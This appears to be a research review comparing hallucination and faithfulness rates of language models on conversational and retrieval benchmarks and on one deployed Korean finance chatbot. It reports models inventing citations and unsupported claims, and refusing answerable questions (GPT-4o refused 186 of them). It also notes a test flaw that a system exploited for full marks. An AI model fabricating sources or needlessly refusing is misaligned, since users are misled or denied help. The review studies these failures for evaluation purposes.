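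Some of the expected replies look like existing human replies with a citation added in front. Training on these could teach a model to attribute a speaker's own remarks to a source. One Hindi output, which the paper marks as correctly cited, misreports its source by attributing to the passage a personal remark that translates as "I did not know". The remark would be harmless without the citation.

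Citations could reduce the need for copying, since a user can check a paraphrase against the cited passage. Pandya did not measure copying, so it is unclear whether the trained models paraphrased their sources or copied them.

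## How often current models still depart from supplied knowledge in conversation

Recently published hallucination rates for small models on Wizard of Wikipedia and FaithDial range from zero to over 90%, depending on the model and the score. Pandya reports the lowest rates, including a questionable 0.0% for three models in English, on conversations drawn partly from both datasets. On the same automatic score, Mistral-7B's rate fell from 7.8% to 1.4% during training. Yang and colleagues tested models that had rates of 8% to 13% on FaithDial with ordinary decoding. In one of their examples, a model using this kind of decoding mixed up song titles and album names and added songs that could not be confirmed from the supplied knowledge.

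*Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (Ali, Zoabi and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates, for Dream-7B, a model that refines a whole reply over several passes instead of writing it word by word. FaithDial's own critic flagged 85.9% of its replies on the full test set. In another comparison, probably on a smaller sample, the critic flagged 92% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 93%. After the researchers edited the model's weights to weaken patterns associated with hallucination, the two judges no longer agreed closely, with the critic flagging 74% and Claude 50%.

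These scores are weak evidence about the leading chatbots, and better models would not fix the weaknesses of the datasets. Because most human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia go beyond the gold sentence, a faithful model loses points on any score that compares its output with them. FaithDial's editors corrected the replies, but word overlap is still misleading. When Ali and colleagues tried an existing editing method, Nullu, on Dream, it gave a higher token F1 (a word-overlap score) than their own method (35.0 against 33.3), but the critic flagged more of its replies (82.9% against 75.4%).

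Both datasets also supply only one short sentence per turn, so the model never has to find the relevant passage among others. Both have been public for years, so current models have probably seen some of the conversations in training, and almost certainly the Wikipedia articles behind them. A fact that matches the supplied sentence may therefore come from memory.

### Conversations with several passages

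*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues at IBM, 2025) is a more realistic test, built from 110 conversations between people and a retrieval system, averaging 7.7 turns. The conversations cover Wikipedia, finance, government and cloud-computing documents. In each of the 842 tasks, a model must write the next reply, given the conversation so far. Even the best models of the time struggled, particularly with later turns and with questions whose answers were not in the documents.

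Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 666 new tasks for *MTRAG-UN*, with more of the difficult turns, and added documents from banks and telephone companies. Annotators wrote the conversations with a program that retrieved passages and drafted replies. Some of the users' questions have no answer in the documents. Others are too vague to answer without clarification, or make sense only after the earlier turns, such as "its address?" following a question about Apple's chief executive. In 15% of the tasks, the user asks for clarification or disputes the previous reply. Questions with no answer or only a partial one make up 28% of the tasks, up from 15% in MTRAG, and only 8% of the tasks are the opening turn of a conversation.

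The researchers prompted models to base a reply of under 150 words on the documents, to say so if the documents contained no answer, and to ask for more information if the question was unclear. They supplied up to ten passages already known to be relevant in one condition and the top five results from a search program in the other. A language model then scored faithfulness with RAGAS, a method that splits a reply into statements and calculates the share that the passages support. The method does not distinguish unsupported statements from contradictions.

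| Replies by | Faithfulness, relevant passages supplied | Faithfulness, passages from search |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators (the target replies) | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Qwen-30B | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Large | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Rosenthal and colleagues adjusted the scores for whether a question had an answer, so a model gets full marks for replying that it lacks the information when the passages don't contain it. A score of 0.65 therefore does not mean that 35% of the statements were unsupported. The annotators' replies also scored below 1, so the gap of 0.20 between them and the best model is a better measure of how much models could still improve than the distance from a perfect score.

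The annotators' score fell to 0.69 when the passages came from search, although their replies were the same in both conditions, probably because the search missed some of the passages they had used. The models' scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.06, because the models could base their replies on whatever the search returned. But a reply can be faithful to the retrieved passages and still fail to answer the question. The best search method placed an average of 49% of the relevant passages in its top five results. The figure was only 32% for banks and 39% for telephone companies, partly because competing companies have similar pages about similar products. For example, one bank's page on current accounts is a natural hard distractor for a question about another bank's current accounts.

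None of the models in the 2025 study handled unanswerable questions well. In the newer study, DeepSeek-V3 and the two GPT-OSS models often admitted that they lacked the information, while most of the others did worse on these questions than on answerable ones. All the models did poorly on vague questions because they tended to pick a plausible interpretation and answer that, and such a reply can be faithful to a passage but miss what the user meant.

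The best scores, those of gpt-oss-120b, should be read with caution because the model also served as a judge. It led by only 0.02 on faithfulness and by 0.08 on a score that a language model gives by comparing each reply with the annotators' version. Its ratings matched human ratings about as well as those of the judge used in 2025, so a large bias is less likely, but it may still have rated its own replies too highly.

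### Supplied passages and the system's own search

MTRAG also became the basis of a competition, Task 8 of SemEval-2026, part of an annual series in which research teams tackle the same language problems. In one track, the organizers supplied the relevant passages. In another, each system had to search for its own. The official score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness (f), word and meaning overlap with the target reply (a), and a language model's rating of the reply against the target (b):

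score = 3 / (1/f + 1/a + 1/b)

The harmonic mean gives most weight to the lowest component. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Meng and Ilvovsky, 2026) reports a faithfulness score of 0.73, but lower scores for overlap (0.38) and the comparison with the target (0.60) reduced the harmonic mean to 0.53. The table includes the winner with supplied passages and three other teams.

| Team | Passages | Faithfulness | Official score |
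|---|---|---|---|
| Bondarenko and colleagues | supplied | 0.93 | 0.783 |
| Lupart and colleagues | supplied | 0.60 | 0.512 |
| Lupart and colleagues | own search | 0.66 | 0.487 |
| Meng and Ilvovsky | own search | 0.73 | 0.531 |
| Elchafei and colleagues | own search | 0.27 | 0.324 |

The best system that did its own search scored 0.586, about 0.2 below the best system with supplied passages. Different teams built the two systems, so the gap is not due to searching alone. Scores also vary widely among systems. *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Elchafei, Emam and colleagues, 2026) reports a faithfulness of 0.27, well under half that of Meng and Ilvovsky in the same track.

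*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system in the track with supplied passages. Seven language models each wrote a reply, and GPT-4o-mini chose the one it rated most faithful. On answerable questions, this scored barely higher overall than the best single model (0.785 against 0.782). The team estimated faithfulness on the full test at 0.98, while the organizers' figure was 0.93. The team's estimate was probably inflated because GPT-4o-mini both chose the replies and scored them.

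Bondarenko and colleagues also found a serious flaw in the test. Of its 507 questions, 97 were unanswerable, and none of these came with any passages. Their program detected the missing text and returned "I don't have an answer", which earned full marks. An actual search would nearly always return something, and the model would have to recognize that it was irrelevant. The test therefore measures how systems respond to missing knowledge, but hardly measures resistance to distractors. They recommend adding irrelevant passages to these questions.

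Some models answered unanswerable questions even when they were given no passages, which left any factual answer unsupported. Without passages, Meno-Lite, the team's own 7-billion-parameter model, responded that it had no answer to only 54% of these questions. The much larger Qwen2.5-32B did substantially worse.

The scores depend strongly on the test conditions. Bondarenko and colleagues measured Llama-3.3-70B's faithfulness at 0.86, whereas it scored 0.62 on the MTRAG-UN conversations. The two studies used different prompts, judges and selections of questions, so a score from one can't serve as a baseline for the other, even for the same model.

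In *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues (2026) describe the system they entered in both tracks. Surprisingly, its replies were more faithful when it used passages it had found itself than when it used the supplied ones. The difference was larger before the adjustment for admitting ignorance (0.80 against 0.59). They suggest that GPT-4.1 did better with the passages the system had found because it had also ranked them. They think it may have left out parts of the evidence in the supplied passages, but that should not make the remaining statements less supported.

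The missing passages could explain most of the difference more simply. If replies to the 97 questions without passages all scored 0, a system with a faithfulness of 0.80 on the other 410 would average 0.80 × 410/507, or 0.65. Better search made the replies more useful, but not noticeably more faithful to the passages. Lupart and colleagues found correlations of 0.48 and 0.41 between search quality and the two scores based on the target reply, but almost none (0.08) between search quality and faithfulness.

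### What happens over several turns

Later turns are harder in MTRAG, but they also contain different questions from earlier ones. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, separated the two effects by asking the same question in different ways. They split each of 750 questions that require combining several facts into clues. A model received either the full question at once or one clue per turn from a simulated user. For example, the user might first ask about a television series and then add that "it was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire". The system searched again before every reply.

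The study covered ten language models, seven search methods and 1.5 million simulated conversations. The F1 score here measured the word overlap between the model's short answer and the correct one.

| How the question arrived | Average F1 (0–100) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 43.6 | – |
| In clues, searching with all the user's messages so far | 38.5 | 11.7% |
| In clues, searching with the latest message only | 36.5 | 16.3% |

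These figures probably understate the loss, because a model could attempt an answer at several points in a conversation and the researchers counted only its best attempt. Answers also became less consistent, and differences between repeated runs of the same conversation grew by 47%.

Models without any search lost 17% of their score when the question came in clues, so search is not the main cause of the loss. Search can add to it, though, when a clue such as "that person's birthplace" is used alone as the query. In other cases, the search found the necessary passages over several turns but the model failed to combine them. HippoRAG2, the search method that did best on full questions, lost the most points in conversation. For some search methods, repeating the earlier clues in later messages removed nearly all of the loss.

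Handa and Azad measured correctness, so a wrong answer is not necessarily unfaithful. It may be faithful to an irrelevant passage, contradict a relevant one or have no support at all. The SemEval results don't show how faithfulness changes over a conversation either. Lupart and colleagues found that replies resembled the target less as conversations grew longer, although their search results did not clearly get worse. They left faithfulness out of this analysis because they assumed it does not depend on the number of turns. That assumption needs testing, since a model can repeat its own earlier errors.

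### When the model finds its own sources

A test where models choose their own sources gives some evidence of such repetition. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 950 opening questions for *HALLUHARD*: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model playing the user then asked two follow-up questions. The model under test received no passages but had to cite a source for each factual claim. Some models could search the web, while the others had to cite from memory.

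For each of the three subjects other than programming, the researchers used 100 opening questions and checked up to five claims per reply. Another language model looked for the cited source and read its full text where possible. A claim failed if the source did not exist, if its details were wrong, or if it did not support what the tested model attributed to it. A programming reply failed as a whole if it used a package or function that does not exist. The table gives the average failure rate over the four subjects and a breakdown for research questions.

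| Model | Failed, all subjects (%) | Research: wrong or missing source (%) | Research: content not supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8 | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 38.2 | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2 | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Web search greatly reduced wrong citations, but many claims still lacked support in the source they cited. In one example, a claim correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but describes its questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The paper says the answers should not change over time, so the claim contradicts its source. The published rates combine such contradictions with claims that the source doesn't mention.

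A model can fail in HalluHard without departing from a source it had read. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found, so a model might cite a paper after seeing only its title or a short extract and fill in the rest from memory. In a test with fixed passages, the model has the whole source in its input. HalluHard's 30% combines errors in searching, choosing sources and reporting them, so it can't be compared directly with rates on FaithDial or MTRAG.

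Fan and colleagues argue that tests with supplied text have their own weakness, because they also measure whether a model obeys the instruction to use only that text. That is a fair objection when studying a model's general tendency to invent facts. But if a company needs its chatbot to keep to the company's documents, the test should also measure whether the model obeys that instruction.

For legal, medical and research questions, failure rates generally rose over the three turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply reappeared later, which fits the idea that models build on their own mistakes. For programming questions, the failure rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

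On just over 120 claims about research papers, the judge agreed with people 87.9% of the time about whether a source supported the claim, while two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. This level of error is too small to explain the difference between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 with web search on research questions, but it could explain small differences between models.

Opus 4.5's rate of 30% was the best result in early 2026, but newer Claude models have since superseded Opus 4.5. They may well have improved on its rate, as OpenAI's models did between versions, going from 64.8% for GPT-5-thinking to 53.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking, both without search. Even so, the newer Claude models' rate on this test could still be far from zero.

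### Fixed documents without a conversation

Two well-known leaderboards supply the source text but test single requests. Google's FACTS Grounding gives a model a long document and asks it to answer a question or carry out a task using only that document. Language models judge the response, which fails if it contains unsupported claims or doesn't properly address the request. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-generated summary of the research, GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%.

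On these figures, 30% to 38% of responses failed. This measure is much stricter than the share of supported statements, because one unsupported statement can make a long response fail. If each statement independently had a 96% chance of being supported, a response with ten statements would be fully supported only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). Unhelpful responses also count as failures, and the scores don't separate contradictions of the supplied knowledge from additions to it. All three models now have successors.

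Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, runs a leaderboard in which models summarize documents and an automatic classifier checks whether each summary is consistent with its document. Vectara has replaced the original documents with a larger and harder set, intended to challenge models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Inconsistency rates from before and after the change are not comparable, since a newer model can have a higher rate merely because its documents were harder. Summarizing also leaves out much of what makes conversation difficult, because every document is relevant and there are no earlier turns to interpret.

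### An assistant in use

Studies of deployed assistants are more realistic than any of these benchmarks, but companies seldom publish the conversations. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a field test of a Korean finance chatbot that answers from retrieved documents. Human reviewers flagged 960 of 2,265 replies for some kind of error, including outdated sources and answers that were too long. Finance experts helped examine 434 of the flagged replies in detail and confirmed hallucinations in 224, or 51.6%. Applying that share to all 960 gives an estimated hallucination rate of 21.9% across the 2,265 replies.

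The study counts several different faults as hallucination. The last column applies each fault's share of the 224 cases to the overall estimate.

| Fault | Cases | Estimated share of all replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Added an unsupported detail or opinion | 82 | 8.0 |
| Answered although the passages contained no answer | 65 | 6.4 |
| Contradicted the passages or an earlier turn | 45 | 4.4 |
| Gave an irrelevant answer | 21 | 2.1 |
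| Refused although the passages contained the answer | 11 | 1.1 |

Irrelevant answers and needless refusals don't help the user, but they aren't necessarily unfaithful to the passages. Without them, the estimated rate is about 19%. There were 147 unsupported answers and additions, and 45 contradictions. Of the contradictions, 22 were wrong numbers and 11 were conflicts with earlier turns. Contradictions were less common but may be more harmful, since a wrong interest rate can cost a customer money.

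The estimate assumes that the 434 replies were typical of all those flagged, and that the assessors missed no hallucinations among the other 1,305. It also covers only one service, whose language model Cho and colleagues don't name. It is still useful evidence because the replies came from a real system, people judged them, and the results separate unsupported statements from contradictions.

Cho and colleagues also tested two general models on 404 questions from their benchmark, giving them ten retrieved passages per question. The conversations before each question were simulated. GPT-5-mini judged the replies, and a keyword search identified refusals. Accuracy figures elsewhere in the paper imply that the passages contained an answer to 352 of the questions but not to the other 52.

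| Fault | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 9 | 10 |
| Unsupported addition | 4 | 9 |
| Irrelevant answer | 1 | 2 |
| Answered although the passages contained no answer | 14 | 44 |
| Refused although the passages contained the answer | 186 | 3 |

Gemini and GPT-4o were usually faithful when they answered from suitable passages, and each contradicted its sources in only about 2% of replies. But Gemini answered about 85% of the questions that had no answer in the passages, while GPT-4o refused about 53% of those that did. A test that counted only unfaithful replies would not penalize these refusals, and would rank GPT-4o well ahead, with 27 such replies to Gemini's 63. Both models are now old, and newer ones may better balance answering and refusing.
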